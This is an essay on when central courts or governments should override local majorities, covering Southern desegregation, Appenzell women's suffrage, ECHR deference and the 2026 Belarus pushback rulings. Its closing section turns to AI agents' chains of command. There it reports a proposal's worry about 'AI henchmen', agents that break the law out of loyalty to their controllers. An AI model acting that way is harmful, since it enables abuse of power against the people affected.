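A community could also defeat a court order while obeying it. In 1963 a federal court made Tuskegee High School in Alabama admit twelve Black students. Every white student left. The state closed the school, and a judge split the twelve evenly between two other white high schools. The white students left those schools too, most of them for a new private academy. In April 1964 a fire destroyed one of the two schools.

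Rosenberg compiled the percentage of Black pupils in the eleven Southern states who attended school with any white pupils:

| School year | Share (%) | School year | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001 | 1962–63 | 0.45 |
| 1955–56 | 0.12 | 1963–64 | 1.2 |
| 1956–57 | 0.14 | 1964–65 | 2.3 |
| 1957–58 | 0.15 | 1965–66 | 6.1 |
| 1958–59 | 0.13 | 1966–67 | 16.9 |
| 1959–60 | 0.16 | 1968–69 | 32.0 |
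| 1960–61 | 0.16 | 1970–71 | 85.9 |
| 1961–62 | 0.24 | 1972–73 | 91.3 |

A child who started first grade in autumn 1954 would have finished high school in 1966, when about 94 per cent of Black pupils in the South still had no white schoolmates.

Even these figures overstate desegregation in the South, because a single white pupil could make a whole school count as desegregated. TIME's *Desegregation Prospects* (1960) described a Miami school with 490 Black pupils and eight white ones. The Arkansas total later fell from 1,084 to 366 when one white pupil left an otherwise all-Black school.

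Desegregation went much further in the border states. In 1963–64, 54.8 per cent of Black pupils there and in Washington, D.C., attended school with white pupils (Southern School News, 1964). In the same year Alabama had 21 such pupils, South Carolina ten and Mississippi none. Southern School News' *Ten Years in Review* (1964) reported that about 86 per cent of the desegregated districts across the South and the border area had desegregated without a court order. This is good evidence that some local majorities will give way once a national court has declared the rule, but weaker evidence that they would have changed by themselves, since all of these districts knew about *Brown*.

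### Money or judges?

By 1964, only 7 per cent of Southern districts were under a court order to desegregate, and nearly 75 per cent had no racial mixing (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2007, *From Brown to Busing*). Desegregation depended on lawsuits against one district at a time, and parents who sued risked their jobs and sometimes their lives.

Congress changed this with two laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let federal agencies withhold money from programmes that discriminated, and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 greatly increased funding for schools in poor areas. The federal share of school budgets in the Southern states rose from between 4.6 and 11.1 per cent in 1963–64 to between 12 and 27.8 per cent in 1971–72. Under the federal education department's 1966 guidelines, a district that had moved 8 or 9 per cent of its Black pupils into desegregated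 schools had to double that share, and one that had moved 4 or 5 per cent had to triple it.

Rosenberg credits Congress with most of the change, along with the South's wish to attract industry and a decline in white support for segregation. He thinks stricter wording in 1955 would have made no difference, because the justices had too little political support to enforce it. The timing fits his account, but in the same years the Voting Rights Act came into force and the Justice Department gained the power to sue school districts.

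In *Paying for Progress*, Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009) isolated the effect of the money by comparing the gap between poor and rich districts across states that spent different amounts on schools. A district's grant was roughly its number of poor children multiplied by half of what its state had been spending on each pupil. Suppose one state spent $1,000 a pupil and another $2,000, so that each poor child brought in $500 in the first and $1,000 in the second. A district where a fifth of the children were poor would get $100 per pupil in the first state and $200 in the second, while one where three-fifths were poor would get $300 or $600. Poor districts thus had $200 more per pupil at stake than rich ones in the first state, and $400 more in the second. If the money mattered, poor districts should have desegregated more, relative to rich ones, in the state that spent more. This comparison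 removes the effects of anything that poor districts everywhere had in common and anything that affected a whole state equally.

The economists applied it to 916 districts in ten Southern states in 1966, leaving out districts that were already under court supervision in 1964. Each extra $100 in grants per pupil, in 2007 dollars, lowered the chance that a district had fewer than 2 per cent of its Black pupils in desegregated schools by 8.4 percentage points. It raised the chance that the share was between 2 and 6 per cent by 12.9 points. The grants had no detectable effect above 6 per cent. The size of the later grants also had no detectable relationship with desegregation in 1964, before the programme existed, which makes it less likely that the better-funded districts had been more willing to desegregate all along.

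Districts therefore did about as much as the government required for them to receive the money. By these estimates, the average district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil, more than 70 per cent of its spending per pupil, to go beyond token desegregation. The average grant was $277. The grants account for about 36 per cent of the move away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966, but very little of the overall increase in contact between Black and white pupils.

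Each extra $100 in grants in 1966 also made a district about 10 percentage points less likely to be under a court order in 1970, although it was no more integrated by then.

Much of the early desegregation took place under "free choice" plans, which let families apply to any school in the district. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Southern School Desegregation, 1966-67* (1967) explains that these plans left the burden of change on Black parents, some of whom suffered violence or economic reprisals for choosing a white school. In New Kent County, Virginia, no white family chose the Black school in three years, and 85 per cent of Black pupils stayed there. In *Green v. County School Board* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the county needed a plan that "promises realistically to work now". In October 1969 the court ended the "all deliberate speed" standard by ordering districts in Mississippi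 to desegregate at once.

Between the autumns of 1968 and 1970, the share of Southern Black pupils in schools with no white pupils fell from 68 to 14 per cent, according to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Percentage of African Americans Attending Public Schools at Increasing Levels of Isolation* (1971). President Nixon's administration had stopped enforcing the threat to cut funding in 1969, so the tougher court rulings explain this change, the largest in the series, better than money does. This counts against Rosenberg's view that the wording of rulings hardly mattered, although his account of the first decade holds up well. The judges who decided *Green* in 1968 also drew on the education department's guidelines, help that the judges of 1955 lacked.

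The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that *Brown* provoked a backlash that halted gradual racial change in the South and brought hardliners to power. Their violence against demonstrators in Birmingham and Selma then turned Northern opinion in favour of the Acts of 1964 and 1965. If he is right, defenders of local autonomy are correct that outside intervention can make a majority more stubborn. But gradual change had not reached the schools of Mississippi or Alabama by 1954, and it is hard to see why it would have reached them soon.

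### The retreat after 1974

In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed judges to order busing, which took pupils to schools outside their neighbourhoods. Three years later, in *Milliken v. Bradley*, it limited that power by five votes to four. A federal judge had found that Detroit's schools were unlawfully segregated and wanted a plan that included 53 suburban districts, because the city had too few white pupils left to integrate its schools. The majority held that he could include only suburbs that had contributed to the segregation, and stressed the tradition of local control over schools. A white family could therefore avoid a desegregation order by moving a few miles to a district with white schools, much as Tiebout expected people to move towards the services they preferred.

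In the 1990s the court made it easier for districts to escape supervision. By Gary Orfield and Erica Frankenberg's count, the share of Southern Black pupils in majority-white schools peaked at about 44 per cent in 1988 and had fallen to about 23 per cent by 2011. The rulings do not explain the whole fall, because white pupils also became a smaller share of the population.

The local majority did change in Louisville, in the border state of Kentucky. A federal judge ordered busing there in 1975 and released the district in 2000, and the elected school board then chose to keep its schools integrated. In 2007 the Supreme Court struck down the board's plan, by five votes to four, because it assigned some pupils by race.

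According to Southern Changes' *Deepening Segregation in American Public Schools* (1997), the North and West developed no body of desegregation law comparable to that in the South. Between 1968 and 1970 the share of Black pupils attending majority-white schools rose from 18.4 to 39.1 per cent in the South, while in the North and West it stayed at about 27.5 per cent.

### The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden

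The voters of Appenzell Innerrhoden gather in a square once a year for the Landsgemeinde, an assembly that elects the cantonal government and votes on laws by a show of hands. Until 1991, all of them were men.

For decades the Swiss courts had left women's suffrage to the voters. Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* reports that the Federal Supreme Court rejected suits in 1923 and 1928 by women who argued that the word "citizens" included them. It later rejected a complaint by 1,414 women from French-speaking Switzerland, reasoning that the constitution's authors had plainly meant men and that any change was up to the legislature and the democratic process. But the women seeking the change could not vote on it, and male voters rejected women's suffrage in a national referendum in 1959.

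Swiss men gave women the vote in federal elections in 1971, but the amendment left cantonal elections to the cantons. Women in Appenzell Innerrhoden could now vote for the national parliament but not for their canton's government. The canton's men refused them that vote in 1973, 1982 and April 1990, according to Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhoden women celebrate 25 years of the vote* (2015).

By then Theresa Rohner, who lived in the canton, had gone to the Federal Supreme Court. The cantonal government's minutes record its hope that another vote by the assembly might stop her complaint or persuade the judges to handle it more slowly (Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, 1989). After the assembly refused women the vote in 1990, more women and some men sued.

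On 27 November 1990 the court ruled for them. It held that it could review the cantonal constitution, even though the federal parliament had approved it, because the approval came before 1981, when Swiss voters added equal rights for men and women to the federal constitution. The canton relied on the 1971 amendment, which had reserved cantonal elections to cantonal law. The judges held that this clause only clarified that federal suffrage did not automatically bring cantonal suffrage. It did not exempt the cantons from the later rule on equality, though it still left them free to decide other matters, such as the voting age.

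Innerrhoden's constitution gave the vote to the canton's "citizens" and to "other Swiss nationals" living there, and the court held that both terms now included women, so it did not have to strike anything out or write a new rule. The court had refused to read "citizens" this way in the 1920s, but it reasoned that an old interpretation must be abandoned when circumstances and views have changed. The ruling took effect immediately because the canton had already had nine years to adapt.

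The men might have given in without the ruling. In June 1990 a local committee had launched an initiative for another vote, and the day before the ruling, the cantonal parliament unanimously decided to recommend it, according to the Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden. Isabel Rohner, a scholar of women's movements, reports that people in Appenzell still say it was only a matter of time. They may be right, but the parliament acted while a lawsuit was pending, and the men in the square had voted no seven months earlier.

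The best comparison is the neighbouring half-canton of Appenzell Ausserrhoden, a very similar community that did correct itself. Its men voted to admit women in April 1989, eighteen years after the federal change. Women there had also sued, but the Federal Supreme Court had dismissed their case because they had not first used the canton's own complaint procedure, as Omnilex's *Stimmrechtsbeschwerde inadmissible for failure to exhaust cantonal remedies* records. The men of Ausserrhoden thus got the first chance to act, as exhaustion rules intend, and they took it, though they knew that the women could return to court.

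In April 1991 women took part in Innerrhoden's assembly for the first time, and the meeting was peaceful. Together with the men, they voted down a proposal to abolish the assembly. Ausserrhoden, which nobody had overruled, abolished its own assembly in 1997.

### When the centre was the oppressor

National power has also taken away freedom that a local majority wanted to protect. The US Constitution required states to give up people who had escaped from slavery in another state. Pennsylvania made it a crime to carry a Black person out of the state as a slave without going through its courts. In 1837 Edward Prigg and others seized Margaret Morgan and her children there and took them to Maryland, and Pennsylvania convicted Prigg. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a state could not obstruct a slaveholder's federal right. But Justice Joseph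 Story added that states did not have to use their own officers to enforce federal law, and several Northern states then forbade their officials to help.

Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which used federal commissioners instead. The accused person could not testify and had no jury. The commissioner earned ten dollars for sending the person into slavery and five for a release. Anyone who helped a fugitive escape risked six months in prison.

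In 1854 federal officers in Wisconsin arrested Joshua Glover, who had escaped from slavery in Missouri. A crowd broke him out of the Milwaukee jail, and he reached Canada. The authorities arrested Sherman Booth, an abolitionist editor who had helped to rouse the crowd, but Wisconsin's supreme court freed him and declared the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that state judges cannot release federal prisoners, and it upheld the Act. A century later, in *Cooper v. Aaron*, the Court cited that decision, which had helped slaveholders, against the governor of Arkansas and in favor of the students in Little Rock.

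Local governments have sometimes extended the vote before national ones did. The territory of Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and fifteen states had full women's suffrage before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Utah's legislature enfranchised women in 1870, but Congress took the vote away in 1887 as part of its campaign against Mormon polygamy. In Switzerland, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva let women vote in cantonal elections about a decade before they could vote in federal ones. The same local freedom that let women in Wyoming and Geneva vote much sooner than they otherwise would have also delayed the vote in Mississippi and Innerrhoden.

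### What made override work

The strongest reason to distrust a local decision is that some of the people it affects could not vote on it. Innerrhoden's women had no vote in the assembly that kept them out, and in 1964 only 6.7 per cent of Mississippi's eligible Black residents were on the electoral register. A court that overrules such a majority hardly silences the community, since much of the community had no say. But the fact that people were excluded locally does not show that the centre will treat them better. Margaret Morgan could not vote in Pennsylvania or in national elections, and only Pennsylvania tried to protect her.

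A clear rule makes evasion visible. Anyone at the assembly in April 1991 could see whether Innerrhoden was letting women vote. Under "all deliberate speed", a school board could admit no Black students to white schools for years and still claim to be making progress. Desegregation sped up once officials set percentages and judges demanded results.

Enforcement depends heavily on how hard the losing side resists. The Swiss court needed no soldiers because the men of Innerrhoden accepted its authority, even though they disliked the ruling. In the South, judges needed support from Congress and the president, and for ten years they seldom had it. These conditions help to predict whether a community will obey, but they do not establish whether it should, since the Fugitive Slave Act also had a clear norm and federal marshals behind it.

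Two interventions cannot show how often local majorities correct themselves, because a town that drops an unjust rule on its own produces no landmark judgment. They do suggest that an override is more likely to last when it gives the people it protects the power to defend it. The Swiss ruling gave women votes they could use to defend it. In Mississippi, Black voter registration rose to about 60 per cent by 1968, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *How Segregation Survived*, and politicians there had to start seeking Black votes. School integration gave Black families no comparable power over where white families lived, and much of that integration faded once federal judges stopped requiring it.

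## Can governments widen the margin by declaration? From Brighton to Chișinău

European governments have some power over the Strasbourg court, unlike the men of Innerrhoden, who had none over the court that overruled them. Governments wrote the Convention and can amend it, they pay for the court, and they nominate candidates for judge. Since 2010 they have used conferences, a treaty amendment and an open letter to press the judges to leave more decisions to states.

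Ministers need only agree on a text to issue a declaration, while every member state must ratify an amendment. But unlike an amendment, a declaration does not bind the judges.

### Interlaken and Brighton

When ministers met at Interlaken, Switzerland, in February 2010, they were mainly worried about a backlog of about 120,000 complaints. They called for "a strengthening of the principle of subsidiarity", which they said implied a shared responsibility between states and the court. States were to apply the Convention properly at home, so that fewer people needed to go to Strasbourg. The judges were to avoid reopening questions of fact and national law that national courts had settled.

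When the British government chaired the Brighton conference in April 2012, it was still refusing to carry out *Hirst*, the judgment on prisoners' votes. In January, the European Court of Human Rights had also stopped it from deporting the preacher Abu Qatada to Jordan, where his trial might have relied on evidence obtained by torture. A British draft that leaked before the conference would have written the margin and subsidiarity into the Convention. It would also have barred complaints that a national court had already examined under the Convention, unless that court had clearly erred or the case raised a serious question. This went further than process-based review, in which the Strasbourg court gives weight to careful national reasoning but still hears the case.

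The 47 member states at the time agreed on a weaker text. In the Brighton Declaration they asked for the preamble to mention the margin and subsidiarity, and they described the margin as a doctrine that the court itself had developed. They encouraged the judges to make stricter use of their existing power to reject clearly unfounded complaints, rather than creating a new ground for rejecting them. Nicolas Bratza, the court's British president, told the conference that the judges were uncomfortable with governments dictating how case law should evolve.

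### One sentence in the preamble

Protocol 15 turned the Brighton compromise into law by adding a recital to the preamble of the European Convention on Human Rights. The recital, quoted in the Council of Europe's *Draft CDDH report on the first effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025), gives states "the primary responsibility" for securing rights and a margin of appreciation in doing so, "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the court. According to the protocol's explanatory report, the recital was meant to make these features of the system more transparent and accessible, consistent with the court's case law.

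Judges may use a preamble to interpret the rest of a treaty, but this one mostly describes what they were already doing and gives governments no separate defence. The protocol opened for signature in June 2013 but came into force only on 1 August 2021, because every member had to ratify it.

One early legal use of the Brighton Declaration went against a government. Protocol 15 also removed a party's right to block the transfer of a case to the Grand Chamber. Before the protocol came into force, Poland objected to such a transfer in *Grzęda v. Poland*, a case about its judicial reforms. The court held that Poland, by signing the declaration and then ratifying the protocol, had undertaken to respect the protocol's aims in the meantime.

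Denmark made another attempt when it chaired a conference in Copenhagen in April 2018. In its draft declaration, it asked the court to stay out of asylum and immigration cases where national procedures worked fairly, except in the most exceptional circumstances. After criticism from the court, the Parliamentary Assembly and many academics, the states dropped that request. In the final Copenhagen Declaration, they welcomed the way the judges were developing the margin and added that stronger subsidiarity was not meant to weaken the protection of rights. The declaration was not binding, and after the changes the states were asking for little that the court was not already doing.

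### Counting the words

The Council of Europe commissioned Mikael Rask Madsen, a law professor in Copenhagen, to study whether Protocol 15 had changed anything. For his *Report on the European Court of Human Rights' use of the principle* (2025), he searched 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024 for "margin of appreciation", "subsidiarity", "subsidiary role" and their French equivalents. He counted each judgment once, preferring the English version, and left out judges' separate opinions.

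He found at least one of the terms in 3,776 judgments, or about 14 per cent. The margin appeared in 3,097 and subsidiarity in 1,057, so 378 mentioned both. References became more common from 2010, peaked in 2014 and 2015 and declined from 2020. By the end of the period, the share of judgments mentioning the margin was close to its level before Interlaken.

The court delivered 3,706 judgments between August 2021 and September 2024. Its judges relied on the new recital in 15 of them and applicants in one. Governments also relied on it in only one, even though they had spent nine years getting it into the Convention.

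The study also examined who used the terms. A judgment summarises the applicant's and the government's arguments before giving the court's own reasons, and a word search cannot tell these passages apart, so the researchers used a language model to attribute them. The court used the terms most. A model can misattribute passages, for example where judges repeat a government's argument before rejecting it, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

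Madsen calls the count a proxy. It shows that someone mentioned the margin, but not what they argued or who won. *Hirst* counts as a reference to the margin, although the state lost. The share of cases that mention the margin also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the court decides 100 difficult cases in a year and mentions the margin in 25 of them. If the next year it decides 100 similar cases, again mentioning the margin in 25, plus 100 routine complaints about slow trials that don't mention it, the share falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent without any change in deference.

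The Council of Europe draft suggests that references may have declined because judges now apply subsidiarity without spelling it out. That is possible, but then counting references cannot show whether the court has become less deferential, since a rise would be taken as more deference and a fall as deference that has become a habit.

The study's evidence about vocabulary is more informative. The phrase "shared responsibility" first appeared in a separate opinion by Judges Spielmann and Malinverni in March 2010, a month after Interlaken, and Madsen found it in 36 judgments since. The two judges used it to argue that states should be required to offer remedies that follow the Strasbourg court's criteria. In *Grzęda*, twelve years later, the Grand Chamber also reasoned that shared responsibility obliges national courts to give the Convention full effect. Judges thus also used subsidiarity to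 demand more from governments, which had promoted it to gain more freedom.

### Denmark loses in the new language

Before Protocol 15 came into force, the court relied on the recital in its own reasoning only once, in *M.A. v. Denmark*. The Grand Chamber decided the case on 9 July 2021, about three weeks before the protocol took effect.

M.A. had fled Syria, and Denmark gave him temporary protection in 2015. That November he asked for his wife of 25 years to join him. The authorities refused because Danish law, with narrow exceptions, made people with his status wait three years before applying. He complained under Article 8, which protects family life. Denmark could point to a parliamentary debate and a Supreme Court judgment, the kind of careful process that usually earns deference.

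The Grand Chamber accepted much of the Danish argument. It allowed states a wide margin in deciding whether to impose a waiting period, and saw no reason to question a wait of two years. But it held that after two years, obstacles to living together in the home country must be given increasing weight. M.A.'s wife was in a country at war, and the Danish rule did not allow any real individual assessment of the couple's situation. The judges found a violation by sixteen votes to one, and Denmark later shortened the wait to two years.

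The margin affected the outcome by protecting two of the three years. But its width depended on the usual factors, including the lack of a common European rule, and it is hard to see what the new recital added. The government lost this immigration case under a sentence its own side had wanted, after trying in 2018 to take most such cases away from the court.

### Nine governments, then forty-six

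In May 2025 the leaders of nine states published an open letter. Denmark and Italy led the group, which also included Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The leaders complained that the court had stretched the Convention too far in some migration cases, and wanted more freedom to expel foreign criminals and to act against hostile states that send migrants across their borders. The letter had no legal force. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, replied that institutions protecting fundamental rights cannot bend to political cycles.

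Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had a direct interest in the last request because all three were defending cases before the Grand Chamber about people they had sent back to Belarus. The judges had heard the arguments that February.

A year later, on 15 May 2026, the foreign ministers of all 46 member states adopted a declaration by consensus in Chișinău, Moldova. According to the Council of Europe's *Außenminister der Mitgliedsstaaten des Europarates verabschieden eine politische Erklärung zur Europäischen Menschenrechtskonvention*, they asserted an "undeniable sovereign right" to control who enters and lives in their countries, and described protecting borders as a necessity and an obligation, in compliance with the Convention. They set out their views on Article 3 (which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment) and Article 8, and addressed mass arrivals, hostile states' use of migrants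 and "return hubs". They also reaffirmed their support for the court's independence.

The Chișinău Declaration is a political text and does not amend the Convention. A government could still argue that it has some legal weight, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and all 46 parties agreed to this text. But that rule does not oblige interpreters to follow the agreement, and broad statements about sovereignty and confidence do not settle how an article applies to a particular person.

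A declaration is also weaker evidence of what states think than European consensus is, because a state can sign one without changing its own law or practice. Consensus reflects laws that states have adopted and apply.

### Returned to Belarus

In 2021 Belarus began encouraging, helping and sometimes forcing migrants to cross into Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, whose border guards pushed many of them back. On 24 November 2026, six months after the Chișinău Declaration, the Grand Chamber decided three cases about such pushbacks, brought by Afghans against Poland (*A.R. and Others*), Iraqi Kurds against Latvia (*H.M.M. and Others*) and Cubans against Lithuania (*C.O.C.G. and Others*).

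The judges first had to define instrumentalised migration. In their definition, quoted by Heri (2026) in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, an outside state helps foreigners reach the border of a Convention state in order to destabilise that state or its region, and this is liable to endanger essential functions such as public order, national security and the protection of rights. The judges added that treating people as instruments is an affront to the Convention's values.

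Normally, a state that sends an asylum seeker to a third country without examining the claim must check both that the person faces no real risk of ill-treatment there and that the country offers access to an adequate asylum procedure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border, European Court* (2026) explains how the Grand Chamber changed these duties for returns to a state that is using migrants in this way. The returning state no longer has to check the asylum procedure, and a return does not in itself violate Article 3. But before removing people, the authorities must detect those at particular risk, who fall into two categories:

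- People with evident personal vulnerabilities, for example because of age, ill health or disability.
- People with a specific basis for claiming that removal would evidently expose them to a real and immediate threat to life or risk of serious ill-treatment. They must provide whatever evidence one could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

The outcome of each complaint about removal depended on these categories:

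| Applicants | Category | Article 3 ruling on removal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: first applicant | Specific danger | Violation | Unanimous |
| Latvia: children and the relatives with them | Evident vulnerability | Violation | Unanimous |
| Latvia: other adults | Neither | No violation | Unanimous |
| Lithuania: four Cubans | Neither | No violation | 11–6 |

The Polish case began with 32 Afghans from a camp at Usnarz Górny, on the border. *Polska sędzia surowsza niż cały Strasburg* (2026), an article in the right-wing weekly Gazeta Polska, reported that 30 of them had lost contact with their lawyers and that the court awarded the other two €25,000. The first applicant won his Article 3 complaint because Poland removed him on 20 October 2021 despite an interim measure, an urgent order from Strasbourg not to return him while he was on Polish territory.

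People still on the Belarusian side fared worse. According to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026), the majority described the Polish guards who stopped them at unauthorised crossing points as passive and non-coercive, and on that basis limited Poland's responsibility for people outside its territory. Four judges dissented. As in the Portuguese climate case, the limits of a state's jurisdiction prevented a ruling on the complaint itself.

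BNS's *EŽTT* (2026) reports that the Latvian case had 19 applicants, including three families of four. The judges held that the children could not be properly protected without their close relatives, so the accompanying adults won too. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) reports that Latvia also violated Article 3, through the conditions in which some applicants stayed at the border, and Article 5, the right to liberty.

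The judges cleared Lithuania over the removals but found that it had breached Article 5, so headlines differed on whether to include it. Notes from Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026) named all three countries, while Euronews' *Poland, Latvia violated human rights by removing migrants to Belarus* (2026) named only two. Valdez's *European Court Orders Lithuania to Compensate Cuban Migrants 60,000 Euros* (2026) reported that Lithuania had unlawfully detained the four Cubans for six months in 2022. 14ymedio's *La Justicia europea rechaza una demanda de cuatro cubanos contra la devolución* (2026) gave a figure of €15,000, which matches the €60,000 total if each of the four receives it.

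### Did the court bend an absolute right?

Because Article 3 is absolute, the margin can't justify a breach of it. The Grand Chamber presented its ruling as about the "scope and content" of states' procedural duties, and repeated that Article 3 applies in full even in the most difficult circumstances.

Critics think the change of procedure weakened the right. Mandi Mudarikwa of Amnesty International, which had intervened in two of the cases, said the judges had limited an absolute protection to people who can show evident vulnerability or immediate risk. Schmalz (2026) wrote in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut* that the right now protects people who either are recognisably vulnerable or have very good legal training and support. The Polish case fits that description, since the man who successfully challenged his removal had already obtained an order from Strasbourg.

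PRO ASYL, a German refugee organisation, was milder. Its legal spokesperson, Wiebke Judith, thought the court had tried to take governments' worries seriously while treating the ban on torture as a limit they could not cross. She argued that pushbacks remain unlawful even under the new test, because border guards do not check for individual risk when carrying them out. But she complained that the judges had raised the requirements for applicants and paid too little attention to what happens at the border.

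The rulings also disappointed some supporters of tougher borders. A Polish deputy minister called them a victory, but Szułdrzyński (2026), in *Wyrok Trybunału dopuszcza pushbacki. A Kaczyński i tak się oburza*, argued that they undermined the claims of both the nationalist Law and Justice party and the refugee organisations. States may close their borders, but they may not return a sick person or a family with children without considering the danger. The court ruled against Poland and Latvia unanimously, which suggests that it had not simply given way.

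The judges kept the core of the right, but they made it much easier for a state to violate it without knowing it. The Cubans said they had asked for asylum. BNS reports that Lithuanian guards had recorded their identities and nationality, and that the judges did not regard a wish for asylum as proof of immediate danger in Belarus. Heri notes that Lithuania gave the four refugee status in 2023. This shows that a quick return can miss people with a good claim to protection, though it does not prove that Belarus would have mistreated them or sent them to Cuba.

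The reasoning about asylum procedures is also hard to accept. The judges thought it pointless to ask whether Belarus would offer a proper procedure, given why it had brought people to the border. If Belarus obviously would not, that seems a better reason to examine the claims in Lithuania than to drop the question. The old check would have prevented most summary returns to Belarus, which is probably why the governments wanted it removed.

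### Influence or coincidence?

States demanded more freedom to deal with instrumentalised migration in 2025, all 46 endorsed the subject in May 2026, and the court relaxed the rules that November. This timing raises the suspicion that the court gave way to political pressure, and Heri thinks it clearly meant its judgments to accommodate states' concerns. But the governments had made similar arguments in court before they published their letter, as any defendant may do. The case law had also begun to shift by 2020, when the Grand Chamber in *N.D. and N.T. v. Spain* unanimously refused protection against collective expulsion to two men who had stormed a border fence in a large group instead of using official routes.

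Government influence on the court is not necessarily improper. If the governments persuaded the judges that Belarus was exploiting the Convention, that was legitimate advocacy. The worry is that the judges changed the law to appease the states that fund the court, whether or not they found the argument convincing.

One way to look for influence is to compare the wording of the judgments with that of the Chișinău Declaration. The declaration is a likely source of any ideas they share that do not appear in the parties' arguments or in earlier case law. The judgments' definition of instrumentalised migration is weak evidence against influence, since Heri finds it slightly narrower and more technical than the declaration's. The judges evidently did not just copy the ministers' text, though they may still have started from it.

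Researchers could also repeat Yildiz and Yüksel's comparison for the period after May 2026, comparing subjects that the ministers singled out, such as the expulsion of foreign criminals, with similar subjects that they did not. This will require several years of judgments, because one day's rulings on a single border are not enough evidence.

The next case about mass arrivals may be a quicker test. The Grand Chamber justified its new approach by citing the deliberate acts of a hostile state, and distinguished these cases from earlier migration crises. The ministers in Chișinău were also concerned about mass arrivals in general. If the judges apply the two categories to mass arrivals without a hostile state's involvement, the reason they gave in November 2026 will not explain that decision, and political pressure will become a much more plausible explanation.

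## Could an AI use these doctrines to rank competing authorities?

Governments and companies now use AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work that clerks and lawyers used to do. An agent that checks building sites or screens job applicants may receive an order from one level of government to do something that another level forbids. The margin of appreciation, subsidiarity and their rivals are the most developed answers to such conflicts, but lawyers and economists devised them for courts and legislatures, whose authority an AI agent lacks.

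### Two problems

Suppose a city runs an assistant built on a company's AI model, and the company, the city's managers and an individual inspector can all instruct it. If the assistant has a rule about whose instructions prevail, it can decide what to do when the inspector and the managers disagree. But it can't use that rule to determine whether the city had the power to pass the ordinance that all three want to enforce, so it may still have no way to tell which law binds.

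*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) is mainly about whose instructions count. A principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts, and LaCroix includes the people a system affects as well as those who build and run it. On this view, conflict among principals is a separate source of failure, alongside badly specified goals and unequal information. For example, a predictive policing system can serve the police well while the neighbourhoods it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage such conflicts over time because engineers cannot eliminate them through design.

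The city's assistant has the same weakness. Its residents live under the ordinance, but they are not in the chain of command.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets rules for the company's models, ranks instructions explicitly. "Root" rules, which only OpenAI can write, come first. OpenAI's system messages come next, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users, and finally default guidelines. A higher instruction overrides a lower one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. Lawyers apply the same two principles to statutes. *Costa v ENEL* was partly a dispute about which principle applied, because Italy had nationalised its electricity industry after signing the EEC Treaty.

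The same document's section on obeying the law required models to "operate within applicable legal constraints", which might depend on "the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". If the developer is in Texas and the user is in Germany, the laws of both places may apply, and the section did not rank them. A model that left something out to comply with local law had to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why. OpenAI also told models to do nothing when two root rules conflict, but that instruction did not cover a clash between two laws because the section on law was one level below root.

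Under these rules, text a model finds on a website has no authority over it by default. A statute the model looks up online is therefore only information, and the model must obey it because OpenAI has instructed it to obey the law. Germany's constitutional court reasons similarly that EU law applies in Germany because the German parliament ordered it to.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that an updated chain of command covers how to resolve conflicts between instructions, and that one of the five values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz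 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The stated purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from "violating applicable laws", which makes it more important to know which law applies.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on a fixed ranking. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stressed that the company had explained the reasons behind its instructions. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority on our vision for Claude", which places it above the company's other guidance but not above any government. The January text named Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and their users as Claude's principals, with trust declining roughly in that order. It also listed the rule of law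 and legitimate authority among the many values to weigh when a request might cause harm. Respect for legitimate authority is a reason to take both a city's ordinance and a state's statute seriously, but it does not determine which takes precedence.

### Agents that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals order it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that break the law out of loyalty to whoever controls them. The danger is greatest in government, where an official who wants to abuse power has so far needed other people's help. The paper proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them rights.

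Following the law is a good rule for an agent that receives most kinds of illegal orders. Every level of government forbids forging evidence, for example, so it does not matter which level's law the agent consults. But the agent still needs to know what the law is when two levels disagree. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of how law could guide the design of AI systems, covers legal methods as well as legal rules. The methods matter here because a lawyer faced with two conflicting laws usually starts by looking for a reading that lets a person obey both.

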